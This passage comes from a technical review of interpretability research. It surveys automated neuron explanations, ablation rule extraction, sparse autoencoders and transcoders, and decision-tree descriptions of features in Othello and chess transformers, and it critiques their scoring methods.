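The methods so far depend on a list of facts that a researcher wrote. A language model can suggest properties that are not on the list, such as "many discs along the left edge". In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) introduced this approach for text. They showed GPT-4 pieces of text with a neuron's activation on each word or part of a word and asked for a short explanation. A model then used only the explanation to predict the neuron's activations on other text, and they scored the explanation by the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

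They did this for all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2. According to OpenAI's announcement, scores improved when GPT-4 thought of possible counterexamples and revised its explanations after seeing the neurons' activations on them, but its explanations were still worse than those written by people. The descriptions that Huang and colleagues found unreliable came from this work.

The score may be part of the problem. EleutherAI, a research group, argues that it favours explanations that are too broad. For example, if a feature is active on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't", the explanation "the word stop" covers every case where the feature is active, but also many where it is inactive.

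This bias does not necessarily apply to Othello, where a researcher can score an explanation on a large random sample of positions. Suppose a neuron is on in 60 of 1,000 positions. An explanation that matches all 60 and 120 others has a correlation of 0.54 with the neuron, while one that matches only 20 of the 60 and no others has a correlation of 0.57. The score therefore penalizes the 120 false matches about as much as the 40 missed positions.

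Later methods have changed how explanations are written more than how they are scored. *NeuronScope*, for example, also uses this correlation, measured on held-out text. To match a tree with an R-squared of 0.7, an explanation would need a correlation of at least 0.84. Oikarinen and colleagues note that researchers have not agreed on a score and often choose one without theoretical justification, which makes results from different papers hard to compare.

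A sentence is easy to read but may be too vague to test. For example, "fires when the left edge is contested" could describe many different sets of positions. In Othello, the language model could instead write each suggestion as a short program that returns yes or no for any position. A tree could then split on the programs' outputs as it does on the 320 facts, without a second model to interpret a sentence.

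### Rules about what ablation changes

*Neuron-Anchored Rule Extraction for Large Language Models via Contrastive Hierarchical Ablation* (Sovrano, Dominici and Langheinrich, KDD, 2026) uses a language model in much this way. The rules its method, MechaRule, produces predict when removing a unit changes the studied model's answer, instead of when the unit is active.

The units are the individual numbers that an MLP block adds to the residual stream, not neurons in the sense used for OthelloGPT. In OthelloGPT, they would be the 512 outputs of a layer's MLP block, each of which combines contributions from all 2,048 neurons. The same steps could in principle work for neurons.

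One of their tasks was arithmetic with whole numbers from 0 to 299, on three language models with up to 7 billion parameters. The method has four steps:

1. A language model compares correct and incorrect answers and proposes yes/no facts that might separate them, such as "the first number is divisible by 3". A fitting procedure builds many trees from these facts, takes individual ANDs from their paths, and keeps those that improve the prediction of which answers are correct.
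2. A fast estimate based on gradients selects the units that might matter, and the method picks a small, varied set of test problems.
3. The method sets a whole group of units to their average values. If this changes too few answers, it drops the group. Otherwise it splits the group in half and tests each half, until it reaches single units.
4. For each unit that remains, it fits a new rule that predicts which answers change when that unit alone is set to its average.

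The first step shows one way to recover readable rules from an ensemble of trees by keeping a few good paths instead of averaging all the trees.

The third step avoids most of the tests. A search by halves needs 11 rounds and 22 tests to find one important unit among 2,048, compared with 2,048 tests one at a time. Where Sovrano and colleagues could test every unit separately, the group search used 2.14% as many ablations and found 791 of the 1,198 influential units, including 129 of the 133 strongest. Each of those 133 changed at least half of the answers in some set of problems.

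In arithmetic, the method found 485 influential units across the three models. For 241 of them, the rule reached a Matthews correlation coefficient of at least 0.70 on held-out problems. This coefficient is the ordinary correlation between two yes/no variables, here the rule's prediction and whether the answer changed. Squaring 0.70 gives 0.49, so the standard is lower than an R-squared of 0.7. Of the 241 units, 115 belong to a model that solved only 2% of the problems, so their rules are weak evidence of how models do arithmetic successfully.

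Sovrano and colleagues also checked whether the starting rules matter. Across arithmetic and a second task, the method produced 399 units with good rules. It produced 124 when it started from rules fitted to shuffled labels and 342 when it started from groups formed without any rule. The starting rules therefore helped, though less than the comparison with shuffled labels alone suggests.

For OthelloGPT, a tree could predict how far the score of C0 falls when an experimenter ablates a neuron. Suppose the neuron fires whenever C0 is legal along the diagonal, but other neurons compensate for the ablation if C0 is also legal along the row. The usual rule would be "C0 is legal along the diagonal". The ablation rule would be "C0 is legal along the diagonal AND not along the row", which describes when the score depends on the neuron. This method would miss a neuron whose effect other neurons always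 duplicate, and it would not show that a neuron is enough by itself.

This approach takes much more computation than ordinary trees, because one run of the model records the activations of every neuron, but measuring the effect of ablation takes a separate run for each neuron. Searching by groups may not help much in OthelloGPT, because it works best when a few units have large effects, and Lin and colleagues found that single pattern neurons usually have small ones. Also, if an experimenter removes neurons that raise a move's score together with neurons that lower it, the effects could cancel. The group would then appear unimportant, and the search would drop it.

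### How attention copies colours

Some neurons may be hard to describe because of the input they receive from attention. Maar describes this input as the result of what he calls the previous-colour circuit, in which attention copies colours from earlier moves. The MLP block then adds the new disc and flips the captured ones.

Because the labels alternate with each move, a head that reads the position two moves ago can copy the label unchanged, but one that reads the previous position has to swap it. A head transforms everything it reads in the same way, so it can't do both. Most heads in OthelloGPT attend mainly to positions an even number of moves back or mainly to those an odd number back, which avoids the conflict.

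The table shows how the extra weight on recent moves and on flips can correct a mistake, using made-up weights and counting black as positive and white as negative:

| Move | Model's reading of the disc | Attention weight | Strength of the reading | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | white (wrong) | 0.4 | 1 | −0.4 |
| 17 | black | 0.3 | 1 | +0.3 |
| 16 | black, just flipped | 0.2 | 3 | +0.6 |
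| 15 | white | 0.1 | 1 | −0.1 |

The total is +0.4, so the heads write "black" at move 19, although the latest reading was white. Without the extra strength at move 16, the total would be 0 and the colour would remain undecided.

To test the account, Maar reduced the model's vectors to the average vector and the directions for "mine", "theirs" and "flipped", and passed them through the real attention heads. Maar then used a linear probe to read the colour of each disc from the result and from the normal attention output. The two readings agreed 81.8% of the time overall, compared with about 50% for random guessing between two colours. Agreement reached 97% for some combinations of layer, move and square, and differed between the edge and the middle of the board. With only the "flipped" direction, agreement was still 76.8%, so most of the match comes from information about when discs flipped.

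These figures measure how well the simplified input reproduces the attention output, not how often that output is correct. Maar also forgot to include the direction for the square just played, and including it might have raised the agreement.

The circuit is easy to explain in words, but it doesn't provide a rule for any single neuron. It does suggest another input for the trees, the colour that attention has just written for a square. In Maar's example with L1N1411, D3 is already "theirs" on the finished board, so a tree that used only that board would miss the outdated "mine" that the neuron corrected.

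## Using sparse features in place of neurons

If a neuron responds to several unrelated things, any complete description of it will be long. Sparse dictionary methods train a second, wider network that represents a layer's output using thousands of learned features, only a few of which are active in any position. Researchers then look for rules that describe these features instead of the neurons.

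### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

A sparse autoencoder takes one of the model's internal vectors, such as the residual stream after some layer, and rebuilds it from features. Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, give the standard form:

f = ReLU(W_e(x − b_d) + b_e)

x̂ = W_d f + b_d

Here x is the model's vector, f is the list of feature activations, and x̂ is the rebuilt vector. ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. Each feature has a row of W_e, which sets the direction it responds to, and a column of W_d, which sets the direction it adds to the result. The columns all have length 1, and b_e and b_d are lists of constants. Training minimizes the average of

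|x − x̂| + λ × (sum of the feature activations)

The first part penalizes errors. The second, like the penalty in lasso, keeps a feature at zero unless activating it reduces the error term by more than it increases the penalty.

A transcoder has the same form but imitates an MLP block. It receives the block's input x and learns to produce the block's output. *Transcoder-based Circuit Analysis for Interpretable Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2025) gives the usual loss as

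|ŷ − MLP(x)|² + λ × (sum of the feature activations)

where ŷ is the transcoder's output. An autoencoder therefore describes what a vector contains, while a transcoder describes what a block computes.

The difference between autoencoders and transcoders matters for tracing a computation through the model. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) point out in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* that an autoencoder feature typically combines very many neurons, each with its own non-linear curve. A transcoder feature bypasses the neurons by reading from one direction and writing to another. Leaving aside attention and rescaling, its effect on a feature in a later layer is its activation times a fixed dot product. In language models with 120 million to 1.4 billion parameters, transcoders did at least as well as autoencoders on sparsity, faithfulness and readability.

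The two neurons from the discussion of superposition show how a sparse dictionary can separate meanings. If a neuron outputs 1 when it is on, the diagonal pattern for C0 produces the vector (1, 1), the row pattern for F7 produces (1, 0) and the column pattern for A5 produces (0, 1). Suppose the dictionary has one feature for each. It can then rebuild (1, 1) in two ways:

| Active features | Activations | Penalty |
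|---|---|---|
| C0 diagonal | 1.41 | 1.41λ |
| F7 row and A5 column | 1 and 1 | 2λ |

Both are exact, but the first has a lower loss, so training favours a separate feature for the C0 pattern. A tree needs three questions to describe that feature, but a tree for the first neuron must cover two unrelated patterns.

An autoencoder whose only input is the two activations will still activate the C0 feature wrongly when the F7 and A5 patterns occur together. A transcoder may do better because it uses the block's input, where this case may still differ from a real C0 pattern.

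The penalty also makes activations too small. With squared error, a feature whose ideal activation is 2 settles at 2 − λ/2. Researchers have therefore tried other ways to keep features sparse. A gated autoencoder computes whether a feature is active separately from how strongly it is active. A Top-K version keeps only the K largest activations. A JumpReLU version learns a threshold for each feature and sets activations below it to zero. In all three, an inactive feature has an activation of exactly zero, so there is no need for a cutoff such as 10% of the maximum, which Singh and colleagues used because a GELU neuron is rarely at exactly zero.

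### Early work on board games

Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 500 autoencoders on OthelloGPT and as many on a chess model of the same design, which had learned from 16 million human games. Their aim was to compare autoencoders, and board games gave them a list of properties that a good one ought to find. They used two scores:

- Coverage takes each property on the list, finds the feature that matches it with the highest F1 score, and averages these scores.
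- Board reconstruction collects the features that indicate some property with a precision of at least 0.95, and measures how well they recover the board in 1,000 new games.

A feature for "C0 is empty AND D1 is theirs AND E2 is mine" helps to reconstruct the board because D1 is "theirs" whenever the feature is active. It does little for coverage, though, because it is inactive in most positions where D1 is "theirs".

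A feature that matches nothing on the list raises neither score. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that the results therefore depend on the researchers' preconceptions. Many of the features they inspected reflected only surface properties of the input, such as the presence of a certain token. Others indicated a knight on f3, a rook threatening a queen anywhere on the board, or a move that answers a check by creating a pin.

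They also introduced p-annealing, which raises each activation in the penalty to a power p and lowers p from 1 to 0.2 during training. As p falls, the penalty comes closer to a count of active features. Autoencoders trained this way matched gated autoencoders while using less compute.

Autoencoders do not reliably recover the board. Cao and colleagues cite a 2024 report in which Huben and others found only 9 of 180 board-state features in OthelloGPT. They also compared eight types of autoencoder on the vector after layer 5, using each to detect illegal moves from the size of the change between one move and the next. The original vector scored about 0.68 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best type of autoencoder scored about 0.75, but some types did no better than the original vector.

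### Trees for the features of a 6×6 model

Zhang combined sparse features with decision trees to study a model that plays Othello on a 6×6 board. The model has six layers, with a residual stream of 128 numbers and 512 neurons per MLP block, and it learned from about 5.7 million random games. For each layer, Zhang trained one JumpReLU transcoder to replace the MLP block and one JumpReLU autoencoder to rebuild the residual stream. Each had 8,192 features, 16 times the number of neurons in the block. Depending on the layer, only 543 to 3,151 of the transcoder features ever fired.

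The training differed from the usual recipe. Its loss was

L = (prediction loss for the next move) + λ × (number of active features)

with no term that compares the transcoder's output with the real block's output. Legal-move accuracy stayed between 99.3% and 99.6% with one replacement in place, against 99.62% for the original model. Zhang infers that any features without a readable rule reflect the model's own representations and not poor training. The accuracy is weak support for this. A transcoder trained only to keep the predictions right may reach them by a different route from the block it replaces, so its features need not correspond to anything the original block computes.

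The trees could use about 700 yes/no facts. These included the state of each square, the latest move and the flips. They also covered up to six previous moves, which squares anyone had played on, the directions of the latest captures, the stage of the game, and the numbers of discs and legal moves. These additional facts fill several of the gaps in the list that Singh and colleagues used. For each feature, Zhang tried depths up to 10 and kept the shallowest tree with an F1 score of at least 0.99, or the best tree if none did.

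The table gives the share of features whose tree passed two cut-offs. It excludes features with fewer than three active or three inactive examples.

| Layer | Transcoder, above 0.99 | Transcoder, above 0.90 | Autoencoder, above 0.99 | Autoencoder, above 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 58.1% | 84.9% | 35.8% | 50.2% |
| 1 | 16.7% | 75.7% | 28.2% | 61.1% |
| 2 | 10.4% | 67.5% | 20.7% | 63.8% |
| 3 | 4.9% | 48.7% | 15.4% | 63.5% |
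| 4 | 4.1% | 57.6% | 10.2% | 59.1% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 70.8% | 6.8% | 43.3% |

Zhang concludes that early layers encode simple facts and later layers form complex representations. At the strict cut-off of 0.99, the share of features above the cut-off falls from each layer to the next. At 0.90, however, the transcoder share falls until layer 3 and then rises again, and the autoencoder share is higher in the middle layers than in layer 0. The total number of features also differs greatly between layers. The autoencoder for layer 5 has 280 of its 4,108 features above 0.99, a larger number but a smaller share than the 221 of 617 in layer 0.

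The looser cut-off admits trees that are hard to read, since a tree of depth 10 can have up to 1,024 leaves. Zhang notes that most of the layer-5 fits above 0.90 come from deep, complex trees, whereas most features above 0.99 need a depth of 4 or less.

### A simple feature and a complex one

The squares of the 6×6 board are numbered 0 to 35. Transcoder feature N2307 in layer 0 is active until someone plays on square 27 or 22, two of the four possible opening moves. Its F1 score is 1.000. In the game that Zhang examined, the feature was active from the start and switched off at the sixth move, when a player chose square 27.

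Feature N5080 in layer 1 has an F1 score of 0.991, but its tree has a depth of 8 and combines the move history, the board state and recent flips. After the third move of the same game, the feature pushed the model towards a mistake. Setting the feature to zero lowered the probability of an occupied square from 19.6% to 6.2% and raised the total probability of the legal moves from 75.1% to 91.4%. A rule can therefore predict accurately when a feature fires even if the feature doesn't help in every position where it fires.

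The rule for feature N1700 in layer 1, "at least 28 discs on the board AND fewer than three legal moves", has an F1 score of 0.959. The feature's activation rises from 0.9 at move 27 to 11.0 at move 32, so the rule predicts when the feature is active but not most of the variation in its strength.

### The effect of balanced samples

Zhang sampled equal numbers of active and inactive examples for each feature before fitting the trees. This is sensible for rare features, because otherwise a tree could be right nearly all the time by always predicting "off". But the thesis describes no separate test set with the natural proportions, so the F1 scores most likely come from balanced samples too. If so, they are much higher than they would be in ordinary games.

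Suppose a tree finds 99% of a feature's firings and gives a false alarm in 1% of the positions where the feature is off. In 10,000 positions:

| Share of positions where the feature fires | Firings | Firings found | False alarms | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (balanced) | 5,000 | 4,950 | 50 | 0.99 |
| 7% | 700 | 693 | 93 | 0.93 |
| 3% | 300 | 297 | 97 | 0.86 |
| 1% | 100 | 99 | 99 | 0.66 |

The tree is the same in every row. As firings become rarer, there are more inactive positions that can produce false positives and fewer true positives to offset them.

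Features in the 6×6 model fire rarely enough for this to matter. Dividing the average number of active features by the number that ever fire gives a typical firing rate between 1.3% and 7.2% for transcoders, depending on the layer, and between 3.1% and 5.0% for autoencoders. Individual features may fire far less often. One layer-2 transcoder feature fires only when the board is almost full, and it has 29 duplicates, each counted as a separate feature.

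A tree that detects every firing of a feature can raise false alarms in 2% of inactive positions and have an F1 score above 0.99 on a balanced sample. If the feature fires in 1% of positions in ordinary games, the tree's F1 score there is only 0.50. To exceed 0.99 in those games, the tree could raise false alarms in only about 0.02% of inactive positions, a rate too low to measure with a balanced sample that has a thousand inactive examples.

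Exact rules are unaffected, because they raise no false alarms at any firing rate. N2307 would keep its perfect score. The most doubtful cases are rare features with long rules that pass narrowly. The natural score needs no new trees:

F1 = 2πr / (π + πr + (1 − π)a)

where π is the share of positions in which the feature fires, r is the recall and a is the false-alarm rate. Measuring a precisely takes many inactive positions, but these are easy to generate.

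### Changing features while the model plays

To test whether the model uses the features, Zhang altered them in the middle of a game. At move 15, a player had just moved on square 32. The layer-0 transcoder has a feature for "the latest move was 32" and another for "the latest move was 18", both with an F1 score of 1.000. Swapping their two activations changed the predictions as if the move had been on square 18:

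| Squares | Before the swap | After the swap |
|---|---|---|
| 23 and 31, legal only after a move on 32 | 12.7% | 0.2% |
| 17, legal only after a move on 18 | 0.05% | 14.1% |

The effect is almost complete, even though the residual stream still contained the model's own code for the move on 32. Later layers therefore seem to depend heavily on what the layer-0 block adds.

A second test gave a less complete result. Nine layer-4 transcoder features had rules about an opposing disc on square 8. When all nine were set to zero, the probability of a move that would be legal only without that disc rose from 0.02% to 7.37%, while altering an unrelated feature had no effect. But the combined probability of the two moves that were legal only because of the disc fell only from 25.7% to 21.8%. The same test in layers 2 and 3 had little effect, perhaps because other features carried the same information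 or layer 4 restored it.

The autoencoder features also affect the model's predictions. One feature in layer 2 is active until someone plays on square 16. Setting it to zero cut the probability of that move by more than 90% at all 14 points in the game where the move was legal.

Zhang's six experiments are presented as case studies, and all use the same 32-move game. They show that some features have the effects their rules suggest but, unlike the ablations in OthelloGPT, do not estimate how many do. Those ablations covered all 60 playable squares but removed whole groups of neurons.

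### Forests against single trees

Zhang compared single trees with forests of 100 trees on the sparse features to distinguish missing facts from rules too complex for one tree. Both used the same 700 facts and had a maximum depth of 10.

| Which models had an F1 above 0.9 | Transcoder features | Autoencoder features |
|---|---|---|
| Both the tree and the forest | 70.9% | 70.3% |
| Only the forest | 13.3% | 7.7% |
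| Neither | 13.1% | 20.0% |
| Only the tree | 2.7% | 2.0% |

Zhang calls the first group simple and the third "Feature Insufficient", meaning that the 700 facts do not describe those features adequately. If this is right, the main obstacle is the list of facts rather than the limits of a single tree.

For autoencoders, the figures support that conclusion. For transcoders, the second and third groups are equally large, so missing facts and complex rules appear to matter about equally. A forest may also fail for other reasons, such as too few examples of a rare feature or a response that depends on many facts. The third group is therefore an upper estimate of the features that lack suitable facts only if the forests were otherwise adequate, and the thesis has no test of that.

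The 70.3% for autoencoders also conflicts with the earlier counts for separate layers, in which only 49.8% of autoencoder features had a tree above 0.90. The two analyses covered almost the same features, so the trees or the samples must have differed. The corresponding figures for transcoders, 66.7% and 70.9%, are much closer.

### Does superposition cap the fit of raw neurons?

Zhang argues that superposition limited Singh and colleagues to an R-squared of about 0.8, and that sparse features remove this ceiling by reaching F1 scores above 0.99. But 0.8 was one of three cut-offs at which Singh and colleagues counted neurons, not a maximum they found. The two studies also differ in nearly everything that affects a tree's score:

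| | OthelloGPT's neurons | Sparse features of the 6×6 model |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 8 layers, 8×8 board | 6 layers, 6×6 board |
| Facts available | 320 | about 700 |
| Maximum depth | 4 | 10 |
| Score | R-squared | F1 |
| Positions | from 6,000 whole games | balanced samples |
| Layers with the best fits | 5 and 6 | 0 |

More facts, deeper trees and balanced samples would raise the sparse features' scores even if the features were no easier to interpret than neurons. R-squared and F1 are also on different scales.

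The opposite trends over depth are harder to interpret. They could result from differences between the models or units, or from superposition in the early layers. A feature like N2307 needs only facts about empty squares. Those facts were also on the list for OthelloGPT, yet the neurons in that model's early layers fitted less well than those in layers 5 and 6. Perhaps many early neurons mix several such facts, although Lin and colleagues found a clean move detector in layer 0 for every playable square, which counts against this explanation.

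A direct test would be to fit trees to the 512 neurons in each layer of the 6×6 model, using the same facts, depth, score and sampling as for its sparse features. Zhang did not do this. If the neurons scored much lower, that would support the claim. Superposition remains a plausible explanation for some of the poor fits in OthelloGPT, but the thesis does not measure its effect.

### Neurons and features in chess transformers

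*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) compares neurons and sparse features within one model, a network from the open-source chess engine Leela Chess Zero. The network has 15 layers and keeps a separate vector for each of the 64 squares. It plays at grandmaster level even without searching ahead. The researchers, a different group from the one that traced L1N421, trained transcoders with 16,384 features per layer, of which 30 are active for each square. They also trained similar sparse features for attention.

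Three chess players, with ratings from above 1000 to above 2100, scored units from 1 to 5 without knowing which kind they were looking at. One score was for how consistent a unit's activations were, and the other was for how complex its meaning seemed:

| Unit | Consistency | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Transcoder feature | 4.15 | 2.25 |
| Attention feature | 3.73 | 2.54 |
| MLP neuron | 2.05 | 1.45 |

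The transcoder features scored much higher than the neurons for consistency, and this was not because they were simpler. This is better evidence than the Othello comparison that sparse features can have clearer meanings than neurons, but its strength is uncertain because the paper does not report how many units the players rated. An impression that a feature is consistent is also less informative than a rule that someone can check.

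The researchers did write such rules, by hand, for 21 selected transcoder and attention features. They counted a feature as active on a square above 10% of its maximum. The table shows four of the transcoder features, with F1 calculated from the reported precision and recall:

| Where the rule expects activity | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| On an opposing knight | 100% | 100% | 1.00 |
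| Where one's own pawn can capture a piece | 97.0% | 86.6% | 0.92 |
| Where the opposing queen threatens mate in one | 67.0% | 10.0% | 0.17 |
| On the starting square of the model's preferred move | 88.0% | 1.7% | 0.03 |

Precision was above 80% for 16 of the 21 features, but recall was below 50% for ten of them. Here precision is the share of a feature's activity that fits the rule, and recall is the share of the squares fitting the rule on which the feature is active. This reverses the earlier usage, since for a tree that predicts a neuron, the first quantity is recall and the second is precision. Someone who used the rule in the last row to predict the feature would be right on only 1.7% of the squares that fit the rule.

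Lin, Jin and colleagues suggest that the low recall comes from feature splitting, in which the dictionary divides one concept among several narrower features. The rule "on the starting square" may then be true of each narrow feature but not distinguish it from the others. Replacing a neuron that has many meanings with sparse features can therefore produce features too narrow for a simple rule to describe.

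In one position, zeroing a feature had almost the same effect on the model's move as removing the pawn it detected, closely matching the feature's rule. White could checkmate immediately with the queen, but the model gave that move a probability of only 28.8%. Removing White's pawn on g2 raised the probability to 91.7%. Leaving the pawn in place but zeroing a layer-0 feature that detects one's own pawns, on that square alone, raised it to 90.6%.

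The sparse layers do not reproduce everything the model computes. The transcoders and attention replacements all had an R-squared above 0.6, measured over a whole layer's output, so up to 40% of the variance in that output may lie outside the features.

Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Chessformer*, more briefly studied a related network that predicts human moves. They trained a cross-layer transcoder, whose features can contribute to the output of later MLP blocks as well as their own, on the two middle layers that had seemed most interpretable. Of its 8,192 features, they labelled the first 20 in each layer by hand, an arbitrary choice that avoided selecting only the best examples. Many had clear meanings, such as an opposing knight pinned by one's own bishop, but the team marked two of the 20 in the first layer and at least four in the second as not interpretable. Another feature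 responded to either a rook in the corner or a possible move by a centre pawn, so a sparse feature can still have unrelated meanings. Monroe and colleagues call these results preliminary and did not test their labels as rules.

Neither chess group fitted decision trees to raw neurons or cites a study that did. Both networks keep a vector for every square, so a neuron has 64 activations in each position. A table for fitting a tree would therefore need 64 rows per position, one for each square, with facts stated relative to that square, such as "an opposing knight attacks this square". Without such facts, a tree would have to learn how each piece moves separately for every square on the board.
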